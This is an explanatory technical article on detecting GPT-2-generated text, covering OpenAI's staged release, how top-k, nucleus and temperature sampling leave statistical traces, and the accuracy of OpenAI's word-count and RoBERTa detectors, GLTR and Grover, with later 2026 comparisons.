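# Detecting GPT-2-generated text: OpenAI's detector, GLTR and the Grover release argument

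## GPT-2's staged release and the traces that sampling leaves in text

GPT-2 is a text generator that the AI company OpenAI announced in February 2019 and released in full that November. Given a sentence or two, it could continue in coherent English for a page or more. OpenAI feared that people would use it to produce disinformation cheaply, so it released the model in stages, from the smallest version to the largest. In the meantime, several groups built tools to tell machine text from human writing. GLTR, a visual aid from Harvard and IBM, shows a reader how predictable each word is. Grover, from the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI, generates news articles and also works as a detector, labeling text as human-written or machine-written. OpenAI made detectors too, first a very simple one and later a stronger one built on a model named RoBERTa. These tools rely on the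 statistical traces that a program leaves in text by the way it picks words.

GPT-2 is a language model: it gives every possible next token a probability, given the text so far. A token is the unit the model reads and writes, a word or part of a word, and GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 of them. Radford, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, describe how OpenAI made it. They gathered the web pages behind links on the discussion site Reddit, keeping only links that had earned at least three points from other users, and removed Wikipedia. That left slightly over 8 million documents, 40 gigabytes of text, which they named WebText. On this collection they trained four versions of the model to predict the next token. The versions differ in the number of weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model: 124 million, 355 million, 774 million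 and 1.5 billion. (Early documents give the first three as 117M, 345M and 762M. They are the same models.)

In February 2019, OpenAI published the weights of only the 124M version of GPT-2, which let anyone run and alter that model. It held back the larger models, the training code and WebText. *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI's announcement of 14 February, listed the abuses it feared, which were misleading news articles, impersonation, abusive or faked social media posts, and spam and phishing. People could already do all of this by hand, so the worry was mainly that the model would make it cheaper. The samples were uneven. A good one took a few tries, about half were reasonable on familiar topics such as Brexit, and the model sometimes described fires burning under water. OpenAI called its decision an experiment and said it was not sure the decision was right.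 It also knew that other laboratories could reproduce the work. It hoped to limit how many would do so at first and to give the field time to discuss what to publish.

OpenAI began using the term "staged release" in a May 2019 update, to mean publishing a model in steps with time between them to study the risks. According to OpenAI's report, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019), the 124M model came out in February 2019, and the 355M model followed in May with a dataset of outputs from all four sizes. The 774M model came out in August and the 1.5B model in November. OpenAI's reasons for the final release included the lack of strong evidence of misuse. Withholding the model was becoming less effective by then, because other groups had replicated it. OpenAI reported in August that it had spoken with more than five of them.

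### How sampling works

GPT-2 produces text one token at a time. It takes in the text so far, up to 1,024 tokens, and computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. A separate rule then picks one. The chosen token joins the text and the cycle starts again. The probability of a whole passage is the product of the probabilities at each step:

P(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × … × P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

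The person running the model chooses the rule for picking each token, and the obvious rule, always taking the most probable one, works badly. In *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) used the 774M model to generate 5,000 passages of up to 200 tokens under each of several rules. Under the obvious rule, 74% of the passages ended in a loop of the same phrase, compared with 0.28% for human text. Drawing tokens at random, in proportion to the model's probabilities, fixed the looping but made the text incoherent. One passage about stranded whales shifted to a migration of "umidauda", an animal that does not exist. Holtzman and colleagues attribute the incoherence to what they call the unreliable tail, the tens of thousands of tokens that are each very improbable but together probable enough that a random draw picks one fairly often. The model then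 bases its next predictions on text that includes the bad word.

The usual remedy is to remove the tail of unlikely words before sampling. Suppose the text so far is "The committee will meet again on" and there are only five possible continuations. The table shows their probabilities and how three common settings change them.

| Next word | Model's probability | Top-k, k = 2 | Nucleus, p = 0.8 | Temperature 0.5 |
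|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.59 | 0.77 |
| Tuesday | 0.20 | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.12 |
| Thursday | 0.15 | 0 | 0.18 | 0.07 |
| Friday | 0.10 | 0 | 0 | 0.03 |
| Sunday | 0.05 | 0 | 0 | 0.01 |

Top-k sampling keeps the k most probable tokens. With k = 2 those are Monday and Tuesday, whose probabilities add up to 0.70. Dividing each by 0.70 rescales them to 0.71 and 0.29, which add up to 1. Nucleus sampling, also called top-p, keeps the smallest set of most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. With p = 0.8, Monday and Tuesday are not enough, so Thursday is included and the total becomes 0.85. Dividing by 0.85 gives 0.59, 0.24 and 0.18, which add up to 1.01 because of rounding. Temperature keeps every token but raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results. A temperature of 0.5 therefore squares the probabilities before rescaling, which gives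 the most probable token a larger share. A temperature of 1 leaves the model's probabilities unchanged.

The choice between the two cuts matters more with a real vocabulary than it does here. There may be hundreds of sensible next tokens after "She was born in" but hardly more than one after "the United States of". A fixed k is too strict for the first case and too lax for the second. The nucleus grows and shrinks with the context, typically between one token and a thousand according to Holtzman and colleagues, who introduced the method in April 2019. OpenAI had used top-k, with k = 40, for the samples that made GPT-2 famous.

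Both cuts make the text more fluent, and both leave a trace. A reader can't tell from one sentence, such as "The committee will meet again on Monday", that Friday was impossible, but the omissions become detectable over many choices. Text sampled with k = 2 never includes the last three of the five days. If people chose among the days in the model's proportions, they would pick one of those three 30% of the time, and the chance of avoiding all three in twenty such choices would be 0.7²⁰, less than one in a thousand.

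Holtzman and colleagues measured the effect on real text with perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model would be choosing among at each step. Lower perplexity means more predictable text. Human-written web pages scored 12.4, while top-k text with k = 40 scored 6.9 and untruncated text scored 22.7. Nucleus sampling with p = 0.95 came close to the human figure, at 13.1. In *Do Massively Pretrained Language Models Make Better Storytellers?*, See, Pappu and colleagues (2019) trained the 124M model further on short stories, then varied k from 1 up to the whole vocabulary. At low k, the stories repeated themselves more than human stories do and used fewer rare words. Without truncation, the model repeated itself about as often as people do, so the extra repetition at low k came from the sampling rule.

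### Catching the trace by counting words

In May 2019, Clark, Radford and Wu of OpenAI showed that a simple method can pick up such traces. They published a baseline detector, kept deliberately simple, for other researchers to beat. It counts the words and pairs of neighbouring words in a document, then scales the counts so that words found in nearly every document matter less than rarer ones (a standard scheme called TF-IDF). A logistic regression, trained on documents of known origin, gives each word and pair a weight, which is positive if the item is more typical of machine text and negative if it is more typical of human text. To judge a new document, the detector multiplies each scaled count by its weight, adds up the products and converts the sum into a probability that a machine wrote the text. It does not consider grammar, meaning or truth, and it uses word order only within neighbouring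 pairs.

Half the test documents came from GPT-2 and half from WebText, so guessing would give 50%. The baseline reached these accuracies:

| GPT-2 version | Temperature 1, no truncation | Top-k, k = 40 |
|---|---|---|
| 124M | 88% | 97% |
| 355M | 89% | 95% |
| 774M | 77% | 94% |
| 1.5B | 74% | 93% |

Truncated text is easier for a machine to detect. At every model size, the detector does better on top-k text than on untruncated text, by 6 points for the 355M model and 18 for the 1.5B model. Clark and colleagues found that truncated text contains too few proper nouns and too many pronouns, which partly explains the difference. Truncation would be expected to have this effect, because a name is usually one of very many possible names, each with a small probability, while "he" or "it" is nearly always among the top forty candidates.

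Text from larger models is generally harder to detect, although at temperature 1 detection accuracy is slightly higher for the 355M model than for the 124M model. From the smallest model to the largest, accuracy falls by 14 points without truncation (first column) but by only 4 with top-k sampling (second column). A plausible explanation is that top-k adds a detectable distortion however good the model is. Without truncation, a detector can only pick up the gap between the model's probabilities and real human usage, which narrows as models improve. A perfect model sampled at temperature 1 would leave nothing to detect.

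These accuracies hold for long documents from an unmodified model. Accuracy was about 15 points lower for passages of 500 characters, roughly a long paragraph. When OpenAI fine-tuned the 1.5B model on Amazon reviews, detection of its top-k text dropped from 93% to 70%, though about half of that drop was because the reviews were short.

*Automatic Detection of Generated Text is Easiest when Humans are Fooled* (Ippolito, Callison-Burch and colleagues, 2019) confirmed the effect of truncation outside OpenAI, with lower scores. A similar word-count classifier, run on text from the 774M model, was right 79% of the time on top-k text, but only 60% on nucleus text with p = 0.96 and 59% on untruncated text. The task was harder than OpenAI's because the excerpts were 192 tokens long, each started with one token of human text, and the classifier counted only single tokens. Top-k sampling left its trace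 at the start of a passage, where the 500 most common tokens received 80% of the probability. In human writing and under the other two methods, it took at least 1,100 tokens to cover the same share.

People showed the reverse pattern. Ippolito and colleagues asked university students, after a short practice session, to judge the same kinds of excerpt. The students were right 64% of the time on top-k text, 71% on untruncated text and 77% on nucleus text. People notice odd words and contradictions, which truncation removes, but not that common words appear slightly too often. Heavy truncation therefore helps someone trying to fool readers but hinders someone trying to get past an automatic filter.

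An accuracy figure for "GPT-2 text" therefore means little unless the sampling setting is reported with it. The settings leave marks distinct enough that Tay, Bahri and colleagues (2020), in *Reverse Engineering Configurations of Neural Text Generation Models*, could infer them from the generated text alone. Dubois, Yvon and Piantanida (2025), in *How Sampling Affects the Detectability of Machine-written texts*, tried 37 sampling settings on a far more recent model and found that the best detectors were still highly sensitive to the choice.

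### The output dataset

OpenAI released the baseline together with the data used for it. For each of the four models, it published 250,000 samples generated at temperature 1 and another 250,000 generated with top-k 40, for a total of two million machine-written texts, plus smaller sets for validation and testing. It also published 250,000 human-written web pages from the part of WebText that it had kept out of training.

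In May 2019, OpenAI's dataset of GPT-2 outputs was the only way for most researchers to study the larger models. OpenAI published the weights of the 774M model three months later and those of the 1.5B model six months later. Before then, it shared both with selected partners under an agreement summarised by Solaiman and colleagues. Partners had to report every four weeks and submit any manuscript for a safety review 30 days before sending it to a publisher. The dataset came with no such agreement. Anyone could download half a million texts by the withheld 1.5B model, train a detector on them and measure how often it failed, but the dataset did not let them generate new text with the model.

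Ippolito and colleagues used the human-written pages as their human examples because the pages come from the same source as GPT-2's training data. If the human examples were, say, children's books, a detector might learn only to recognise children's books. Holtzman and colleagues took their prompts from the same pages.

Outsiders could do less with a fixed set of samples than with the model's weights. The main release covered two sampling settings but not nucleus sampling, so they could not test how well a detector handled nucleus-sampled text from the 1.5B model. They also could not choose the prompts, look up the probability the model had given each token, or fine-tune the model to see whether detection would still work. OpenAI did add a batch of samples from its own version fine-tuned on Amazon reviews to help people study detection after fine-tuning.

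## GLTR: showing a reader how predictable each word is

Outsiders could not get token probabilities from the withheld GPT-2 models, but those from the smallest model turned out to be a useful substitute. Gehrmann, Strobelt and Rush built a free online tool on this idea, which they describe in *GLTR* (2019). The tool's demo drew 30,000 page views in its first month. The name, pronounced "glitter", stands for Giant Language model Test Room. The tool relies on the premise that text generators stick to probable words, while people regularly choose improbable ones. Earlier generators had made obvious mistakes. By 2019, the sign of a machine was its use of highly probable and "somewhat boring" words, as Strobelt explained in *Visual forensics to detect fake text*, an article from Harvard's engineering school.

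### From a text to a coloured page

A user pastes text into GLTR, and a detection model calculates how predictable each word is from its context. The public version offers two detection models. The 124M version of GPT-2 predicts each word from the words before it. For BERT, a Google model trained to fill in blanks, GLTR blanks out each word in turn and provides the 30 words before and after it.

At every position the tool computes the probability of the word that actually appears, its rank, and the entropy of the prediction. The rank is the word's place in the model's list of candidates, ordered from most to least probable. Take again the opening "The committee will meet again on", with its five possible continuations. If the text continues with "Thursday", the probability is 0.15 and the rank is 3, because Monday and Tuesday are more probable. Entropy measures how widely the model spreads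 its probability over the candidates, whichever word comes next:

H = −Σ p(w) log p(w)

The sum runs over every word w in the vocabulary. With logarithms to base 2, the five days give an entropy of 1.92 bits, not far below the 2.32 bits of five equally probable words. If the model gave Monday a probability of 0.96 and each other day 0.01, the entropy would fall to 0.32 bits. Gehrmann and colleagues expected generated text to contain many low-entropy positions, because a passage made of probable words keeps leading to contexts where the model assigns most of the probability to a few words.

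GLTR then colours the text by rank. A word in the model's top 10 predictions is green, one in the top 100 yellow, one in the top 1,000 red, and anything beyond that purple. The user can change these thresholds or switch to a second overlay that compares each word's probability with that of the model's top prediction. Hovering over a word shows the model's top five predictions. Three histograms above the text summarise the ranks, the probability ratios and the entropies.

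Gehrmann and colleagues demonstrated the tool on OpenAI's best-known sample, in which the 1.5B model continues a story about English-speaking unicorns in the Andes. The continuation has very few red words and no purple ones, and many of the predictions have low entropy. A New York Times article shown for comparison has far more red and purple. Strobelt and Gehrmann's web introduction to the tool notes that the informative parts of a text are almost always red or purple, because surprising words convey the message. They also tried a sports report by Heliograf, the Washington Post's automated reporting system, and found almost everything green or yellow except the names of players and teams. That example is less convincing because they showed no human-written sports report for comparison, and routine match reports by people may be predictable too.

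The unicorn sample came from a model that OpenAI had not released, but GLTR revealed it as machine-generated using the smallest public one. Strobelt and Gehrmann thought access to the real generator would probably strengthen the signal. Tests at OpenAI by Clark and colleagues suggest that it made little difference for top-k text, since the smallest GPT-2 detected the 1.5B model's top-k samples as well as the 1.5B model itself did. Larger detection models did help with untruncated samples.

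### How well the numbers separate texts

To test the measures without a human reader, Gehrmann and colleagues collected 50 articles from each of six sources. The three machine sources were Heliograf, the 1.5B GPT-2 sampled at temperature 0.7, and the same model sampled with top-k 40. The three human sources were children's books, the New York Times, and abstracts in *Nature* and *Science*. They trained simple classifiers on two machine and two human sources, tested them on the remaining source of each kind, and repeated this for every combination.

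The GLTR paper reports the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a classifier gives a randomly chosen machine text a higher "machine" score than a randomly chosen human text. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

| What the classifier used | AUC |
|---|---|
| Word counts (bag of words) | 0.63 ± 0.11 |
| Average probability, GPT-2 | 0.71 ± 0.25 |
| Average probability, BERT | 0.70 ± 0.27 |
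| Rank buckets, GPT-2 | 0.87 ± 0.07 |
| Rank buckets, BERT | 0.85 ± 0.09 |

The rank buckets are the shares of words that fall in each of four ranges of rank. They scored higher than average word probability, and far more consistently, probably because probability depends on how many sensible continuations there are. After "She was born in", even the most likely word has a low probability, but its rank is still 1. BERT generated none of the texts, so its score of 0.85 also shows that the detection model does not have to be the generator.

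The human texts used words outside GPT-2's top 100 predictions about 2.4 times as often as the machine texts did. With BERT's predictions, the ratio was 1.7. People used such words even at low-entropy positions, where the model put most of its probability on a few candidates.

This test's weakness is its choice of human texts. They included children's books and scientific abstracts, so the classifier may have learned partly to recognise genres. Ippolito and colleagues avoided this by using WebText pages as the human texts. They scored 192-token excerpts with the same 774M model that had generated the machine texts. Their classifier used four rank buckets, with somewhat different boundaries from GLTR's colours, and reached an AUC of only 0.52 to 0.56. They attributed the gap between this result and GLTR's to the difference in human texts.

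Ippolito and colleagues' figure of 0.52 for top-k text is hard to explain. If the generating model also scores the text, no word in a top-k 40 passage can rank below 40th, so the bucket for ranks beyond 100 should be empty. A human passage of the same length would normally have several words in that bucket, so a classifier that counts them should do much better. They do not discuss this. Their warning about genre is sound, but the low figure is weak evidence against rank counts in general.

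### OpenAI's total-probability threshold

OpenAI tried an even simpler use of the same probabilities, multiplying those of all the tokens in a document and classifying the document by whether the product was above or below a threshold. Solaiman and colleagues report that the 1.5B model, used this way, detected its own top-k 40 text with 83% to 85% accuracy. The human documents came from WebText, so genre does not explain the result. But OpenAI's word-count baseline reached 93% on the same kind of text. The threshold method's accuracy fell to 76% after OpenAI fine-tuned the generator on Amazon reviews.

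Whether generated text is more or less predictable than human text also depends on the sampling method. Top-k text is more predictable and text sampled without truncation is less predictable, so a detector that flags unusually probable documents will miss the latter.

### What people miss and machines catch

People find top-k text hardest to spot, which is a good reason to give them statistical help. The table compares the students' accuracy in the study by Ippolito and colleagues with that of two automatic methods. The BERT classifier is a version of BERT that the team trained further on hundreds of thousands of human-written and machine-generated passages.

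| Sampling method | Total probability | BERT classifier | Students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-k, k = 40 | 61% | 88% | 64% |
| Nucleus, p = 0.96 | 63% | 81% | 77% |
| Untruncated | 65% | 79% | 71% |

The classifier beat the students by 24 points on top-k text but by only 4 on nucleus text. It also did not always work well on text sampled differently from its training text. A version trained on top-k text was right 90% of the time on other top-k text but only 44% of the time on untruncated text, which is worse than guessing.

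In one machine-written passage, at least two students also noticed that the topic drifted and that some statements were false, such as a description of Atlanta as an information hub of "the nation's capital". Students' judgments varied widely. The best students scored 85% or more, but two chosen at random agreed on only 59% of the excerpts.

### Did the colours help?

Gehrmann and colleagues tested GLTR on 35 student volunteers from a college natural language processing class. Each judged five texts without the overlay, had a brief tutorial on it, and then judged five more with it, with 90 seconds for the judgement task. Each set contained two New York Times texts, two from GPT-2 at temperature 0.7 and one from Heliograf. Accuracy rose from 54.2% to 72.3%. The gain remained statistically significant after they controlled for whether students were native speakers and how hard they found the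 task.

Without the overlay, the students were too trusting. They accepted 56% of the texts as real, including 69% of the Heliograf reports, when only 40% of the texts were written by humans. Someone who called every text fake would have been right 60% of the time, so the students' initial accuracy was worse than it first appears. Their final accuracy of 72.3% is clearly better than 60%, but some of the improvement could have come from the students becoming more suspicious.

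A larger problem is that the overlay always came second, after a tutorial, and no comparison group did both rounds without it. Gehrmann and colleagues assigned texts to rounds at random, so easier texts are unlikely to explain the gain, but practice might. In a study by Ippolito and colleagues, untrained workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, scored about 50%, while university students who had first gone through ten examples together scored 71.4% with no overlay. Those groups differed in more than practice, and the texts were not the ones in the GLTR study. Still, a short lesson alone might have produced much of the improvement in the GLTR study.

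The sample was also small and came from a single class of students studying language processing. The GPT-2 texts were generated at a low temperature, which suits the tool. The experiment is encouraging evidence that the colours help similar readers judge similar texts, but it doesn't establish how much they help. Only 42% of the participants said that the interface made them more accurate.

### Where the method fails

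GLTR works only if the generator favours probable words, as it does with top-k sampling or a low temperature. Text sampled without truncation breaks this assumption, and its improbable words, which GLTR marks in red and purple, could make it pass for human. Gehrmann and colleagues argued that if an adversary deliberately sampled improbable words, the text would become less coherent and might be less likely to fool human readers. That is a reasonable answer for extreme cases, but it works less well for nucleus sampling, which can bring average predictability close to the human level while avoiding the worst word choices.

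A hidden prompt can also make generated words look less predictable than they were. Suppose someone asks for a story about unicorns and publishes only the continuation. "Unicorn" was a probable word for the generator, which had the prompt, but the detection model doesn't have the prompt and may give the word a low rank. In preliminary checks, Gehrmann and colleagues found that the prompt's influence was fairly short-range, and they called for proper tests.

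GLTR is therefore better at identifying text that is probably synthetic than at confirming that a person wrote it. Solaiman and colleagues noted that it is much easier to flag a text as very probably synthetic than to be confident that it is not. People rarely write long passages with hardly any red or purple words, although formulaic writing might produce one. A passage with many of both could come from a person, but also from untruncated sampling or from a model given a prompt the reader never saw.

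The tool also needs someone to read every text who knows the language well enough to judge whether an uncommon word makes sense. Strobelt and Gehrmann acknowledged that it could handle individual cases but not large-scale abuse. Ippolito and colleagues doubted that the colour coding would stay useful as generators got better at avoiding statistical anomalies.

### Later methods based on token probabilities

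Researchers kept GLTR's measurements and looked for better ways to combine them. *DetectLLM* (2023) divides a text's average log probability by its average log rank and drops the minus sign, giving a score that is generally larger for machine text. Chen and Liu objected in *STADEE* (2023) that rank buckets discard the order of the words. They fed a neural network the probability, rank and entropy at each position, along with a measure designed for nucleus sampling. On Chinese text, their method beat GLTR's by about 9 points on F1, a score that penalises both missed machine texts and false alarms.

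By 2026, probability alone had become an unreliable way to detect machine text. Baidya, Baidya and Chawla (2026), in *Detecting the Machine*, still got an AUC of about 0.91 with small GPT-2 and GPT-Neo models on answers by ChatGPT and Mistral-7B. But Tang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Fixed-Context Likelihood*, found that average log probability reached only 0.58 across three other collections. On text from OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B it scored 0.03, meaning human texts nearly always looked more predictable than machine ones. Their own method scores each word twice, once with all the preceding text and once with only the preceding token, and checks whether the extra context helps more than the model's probabilities predict. It averaged 0.95 and caught 80% of machine texts while wrongly flagging at most 5% of human ones.

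Jiang, Schwab and Li (2026) argue in *SPADE* that ignoring the hidden prompt makes detectors less robust. The probability-based detectors they tested caught on average less than half of the machine texts at the same 5% error rate. Trained classifiers can do much better. In *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable*, Saha, Juneja and colleagues (2026) tested detectors on peer reviews. The best probability-based detector found 70% of the fully machine-written reviews, while two commercial classifiers found 96% and 98%.

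## Training a classifier: Grover and OpenAI's RoBERTa detector

A trained classifier learns from labelled examples what separates machine text from human text, so nobody has to choose a rule in advance, such as counting improbable words. OpenAI's word-count baseline was a simple classifier of this kind that used only the frequencies of words and word pairs. In the same year, two groups built detectors from large pretrained models, which had already learned a great deal about grammar, topic and style.

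The conversion takes little work. At each token, a language model produces a long list of numbers, called a hidden state, that encodes the text it has read. Normally a final layer turns the hidden state into probabilities for the next token. To make a detector, researchers add a much smaller layer that gives a single probability:

P(machine) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w·h + b)))

Here h is the hidden state, w is a list of weights, one for each number in h, and b is a constant. At first w and b are arbitrary, so the detector's scores are no better than chance. During training, the program runs the detector on texts of known origin and computes a penalty for each, equal to −log of the probability the detector gave to the correct label. For a machine-written text, the penalty is 0.11 if the detector gave that label a probability of 0.9, and 2.30 if it gave 0.1. After each batch, the program slightly adjusts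 w, b and the pretrained model's weights to reduce the penalty. This is called fine-tuning, and it makes the hidden state carry more of the information that separates the two classes.

### Grover against its own articles

In *Defending Against Neural Fake News*, Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019) turned their news generator, Grover, into a classifier that detects generated text. Grover has the same architecture as GPT-2 and comes in sizes of 124M, 355M and 1.5B parameters, but they trained it on 120 gigabytes of news. Grover processes text from left to right, so they put a special token at the end of each article, where the hidden state can reflect the whole text.

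For the test, Grover generated new bodies for 10,000 news articles from April 2019, and another 10,000 real articles from that month served as the human examples. Grover's training data ended in March, so it included none of these articles. The team trained each detector on 5,000 generated and 5,000 human articles, then tested it on 8,000 others, using the sampling setting that had proved hardest for that detector. Random guessing would give 50% accuracy.

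| Detector | Number of weights | Accuracy against the 1.5B Grover |
|---|---|---|
| Grover | 1.5B | 91.6% |
| Grover | 355M | 79.5% |
| GPT-2 | 355M | 70.1% |
| BERT | 340M | 68.0% |

In the abstract, Zellers and colleagues contrast Grover's 92% with 73% for the best existing detectors. The best rival in the table reached 70.1%, so the 73% may be left over from an earlier draft. The contrast also combines the effects of a detector's size and its kinship with the generator. Of the 21.5 points between the largest Grover and GPT-2, 12.1 separate the two sizes of Grover, and 9.4 separate Grover from GPT-2 at the same size. The 9.4-point gap reflects kinship. The 12.1-point gap is not purely about size, because the 1.5B detector started from a copy of the generator saved 100,000 training steps earlier, which makes it a closer relative than the 355M version. The test included no rival with 1.5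 billion weights.

GPT-2 and Grover share an architecture, so the similarity that matters here between detector and generator is largely in their training data. BERT did get extra training on news, but the step counts and batch sizes in the paper imply that this covered only about 4% as many news passages as the largest Grover was trained on.

A platform facing a new source of disinformation would rarely have 5,000 known examples from it. Zellers and colleagues therefore tried training with only a few articles from the 1.5B Grover and adding articles from a smaller Grover, sampled at various thresholds. With 16 to 256 articles from the 1.5B model and the rest from the 355M model, accuracy was around 78%. Without the smaller model's articles, it stayed near 50%. Both models were versions of Grover, so the result shows little about how well this would work for an unrelated generator.

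### Two kinds of trace

Zellers and colleagues attribute Grover's success as a detector partly to a mismatch between training and use, known as exposure bias. In training, the model always predicts the next word of something a person wrote. When it generates, it has to continue from its own words, including its mistakes. They measured perplexity at each position in an article and found that untruncated Grover text was less predictable than human text, and that the gap grew as the article went on.

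Nucleus sampling limits the drift but leaves a different trace, because the words in the tail never appear. Suppose the generator samples with p = 0.96, and each word a person writes has a 0.96 chance of being among the words the generator would have kept. The chance that a 500-word human article stays within that set throughout is

0.96⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 1.4 × 10⁻⁹

or about one in 700 million. A generated article always does.

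The calculation treats words as tokens and assumes that each choice is independent and that the model's probabilities match human usage exactly. It also ignores that the nucleus usually covers more probability than the threshold. In the earlier days-of-the-week example, a threshold of 0.8 kept words with a total probability of 0.85. If the kept words covered 98% of the probability at each step, the chance would rise to about one in 24,000. That is still tiny, but the result is clearly sensitive to the assumptions.

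A detector also has to identify where the tail begins, which depends on the generator's own probabilities. Zellers and colleagues think this is why Grover does best. As indirect support, they note that the threshold that made detection hardest was considerably lower for BERT than for a Grover of similar size. A lower threshold removes more of the tail, which should help a detector that can detect the gap. For most detectors, the hardest range was roughly 0.92 to 0.98, where the text neither drifts far nor loses much of its tail.

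### OpenAI's RoBERTa detector

In November 2019, OpenAI released a detector built on RoBERTa, Facebook's improved version of BERT. RoBERTa learned to fill in blanks using the words on both sides. It is not designed to write text, and its architecture differs from GPT-2's. Solaiman and colleagues fine-tuned versions with 125M and 356M weights to tell the output of the 1.5B GPT-2 from WebText pages, and reported an accuracy of about 95%. The word-count baseline reached 74% on the same model's untruncated text. The detector's accuracy passed 90% at about 70 English words, and training on passages of random length considerably improved accuracy on short texts.

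OpenAI also tested how well detection carries over between generators and sampling methods. It trained a separate version of the larger detector on each combination of four GPT-2 sizes and three sampling methods, then tested each version on all twelve kinds of text. Each test used 5,000 machine texts and 5,000 WebText pages. The table shows results for two of the versions trained on text from the 1.5B model and tested on text from the same model.

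| Training text | Untruncated | Top-k, k = 40 | Nucleus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-k, k = 40 | 50.2% | 99.1% | 73.3% |
| Nucleus, p from 0.8 to 1 | 94.4% | 96.4% | 96.0% |

The detector trained on top-k text scored 99.1% on the top-k test but no better than chance on untruncated text. To score 99.1%, it must have labelled at least 98% of the human pages correctly. If the untruncated test used the same pages, the detector identified only about 2% of the machine texts there, so it was labelling almost everything as human rather than guessing. It had probably learned to treat a shortage of rare words as the sign of a machine, and untruncated text has more rare words than human text does. All four detectors trained on top-k text had this weakness, scoring between 50.0% and 53.0% on untruncated text from every size of GPT-2.

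Training on nucleus samples worked much better, probably because OpenAI varied the threshold, so the examples ranged from heavily truncated to barely truncated. The detector trained on the 1.5B model's nucleus samples was at least 94.4% accurate on all twelve kinds of text. Detectors transferred less well from small generators to large ones. A detector trained on untruncated text from the 124M model was 99.2% accurate on that model's text and 85.0% accurate on the 1.5B model's. According to the instructions for OpenAI's *GPT-2 Output Detector*, the published versions were trained on a mixture of untruncated and nucleus samples.

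### Is the generator its own best detector?

Solaiman and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-2 as a detector and found it consistently less accurate than a RoBERTa model of equal size. They noted that this partly contradicts the Grover result. They did not publish the GPT-2 detector's accuracies, so the size of the gap is unknown.

They suggest that models built for classification have an advantage because they can read in both directions. That cannot be the whole explanation, since BERT also reads in both directions and came last in the table of Grover results. Familiarity with the material does not explain the reversal either. Zellers and colleagues tested on news, which Grover had trained on, and OpenAI tested on web pages from the collection used to train GPT-2. In both cases, detectors from the generator's own model family had trained on similar text, but only Grover outperformed the other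 detectors.

Two other differences seem more promising as explanations, though neither paper tests them. OpenAI used a stronger unrelated model, RoBERTa rather than BERT. It may also have trained on far more examples, though Solaiman and colleagues do not state how many of their samples they used for training. The Grover detectors had 5,000 generated articles, while OpenAI had published 250,000 samples from the 1.5B GPT-2 for each of two sampling settings. With few examples, a detector must rely on what its pretrained model already encodes about the generator. With very many, an unrelated model could learn the generator's traces from the examples themselves. If so, similarity between detector and generator would matter most when the generator is new and examples are scarce.

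The OpenAI result shows that a detector can be much smaller than the generator. RoBERTa reached about 95% accuracy with less than a quarter as many weights as the GPT-2 model whose text it was detecting, but it needed a large amount of that text for training.

### Why 95% was not enough

In its November 2019 announcement, OpenAI judged an accuracy of about 95% too low for a detector to work alone. The test sets were half machine-written, and real platforms are very unlikely to be. Suppose that a detector catches 95% of machine texts and wrongly flags 5% of human ones, and that 1% of posts are machine-written. These rates are assumptions for illustration, because OpenAI published only an overall accuracy. Out of 10,000 posts:

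| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine-written | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Human-written | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |

Of the 590 flagged posts, 95 (about 16%) are machine-written. A platform that deleted everything the detector flagged would remove about five human posts for every machine-written one. The false-positive rate would have to fall to about 1% for even half the flags to be correct.

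OpenAI recommended combining detection with metadata, human judgement and public education. Metadata is information about how a text was posted, such as how long it took to write, how many accounts share an internet address, and who is connected to whom. Platforms already used such signals against spam written by people. The signals have a lasting advantage because they do not depend on flaws in the writing. Solaiman and colleagues point out that if a generator reproduced the distribution of human text, a content-based detector could not distinguish its output from human writing.

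### Fine-tuned generators

The main 2019 tests assumed that the generator had not changed since the detector was trained. But anyone with the weights can fine-tune a generator on new material, and OpenAI had already seen the accuracy of its probability-threshold method drop to 76% on text from a GPT-2 model fine-tuned on Amazon reviews. For the RoBERTa detector, Solaiman and colleagues report only that training on a mixture of sampling methods improved accuracy on such reviews.

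Newhouse, Blazakis and McGuffie, of the Middlebury Institute's centre on terrorism and extremism, fine-tuned four copies of GPT-2 on white supremacist, Marxist-Leninist, anarchist and jihadist writing, and ran samples through the public Grover detector. The detector had not been trained on any of these models' output. Solaiman and colleagues include the study in their report and describe a large drop in detection compared with ordinary GPT-2 text. Grover labelled only a small share of the fine-tuned output as machine-written, but correctly labelled nearly all the human texts.

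The Middlebury team argued that a detector like this could still be useful for judging an account or a network. If it almost never flags human writing, even one or two flags per hundred posts are grounds for suspicion. But at a false-positive rate of 1%, an ordinary person's account would produce as many flags. The team described its sample as small, and a small sample is not enough to reliably distinguish a rate of zero from a rate of 1%.

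Fine-tuning does not always defeat detection. Solaiman and colleagues also cite a study by Adelani and colleagues in which Grover reached 97% on Amazon reviews from a fine-tuned 124M GPT-2. This is the smallest version of GPT-2, which may have made the task easier.

### The 2019 detectors on later text

OpenAI's RoBERTa detectors stayed available, and researchers still use them for comparison. In *MAGA-Bench*, Song, Cheng and colleagues (2026) compared both sizes with GLTR and two newer methods based on token probabilities, Fast-DetectGPT and Binoculars, on text from 12 recent generators. The table gives their results for ordinary output, with each detector at its default threshold. They report only the AUC for GLTR.

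| Detector | Machine texts caught | Human texts labelled correctly | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI RoBERTa, 125M | 34% | 83% | 0.57 |
| OpenAI RoBERTa, 356M | 20% | 93% | 0.53 |
| GLTR | – | – | 0.71 |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 76% | 84% | 0.84 |
| Binoculars | 84% | 85% | 0.87 |

The RoBERTa detectors were barely better than chance. GLTR is from the same year but did better, perhaps because its measurements are not specific to one generator's output. When Song and colleagues had the generators write more like humans, every detector's AUC fell, and both RoBERTa detectors dropped below 0.5.

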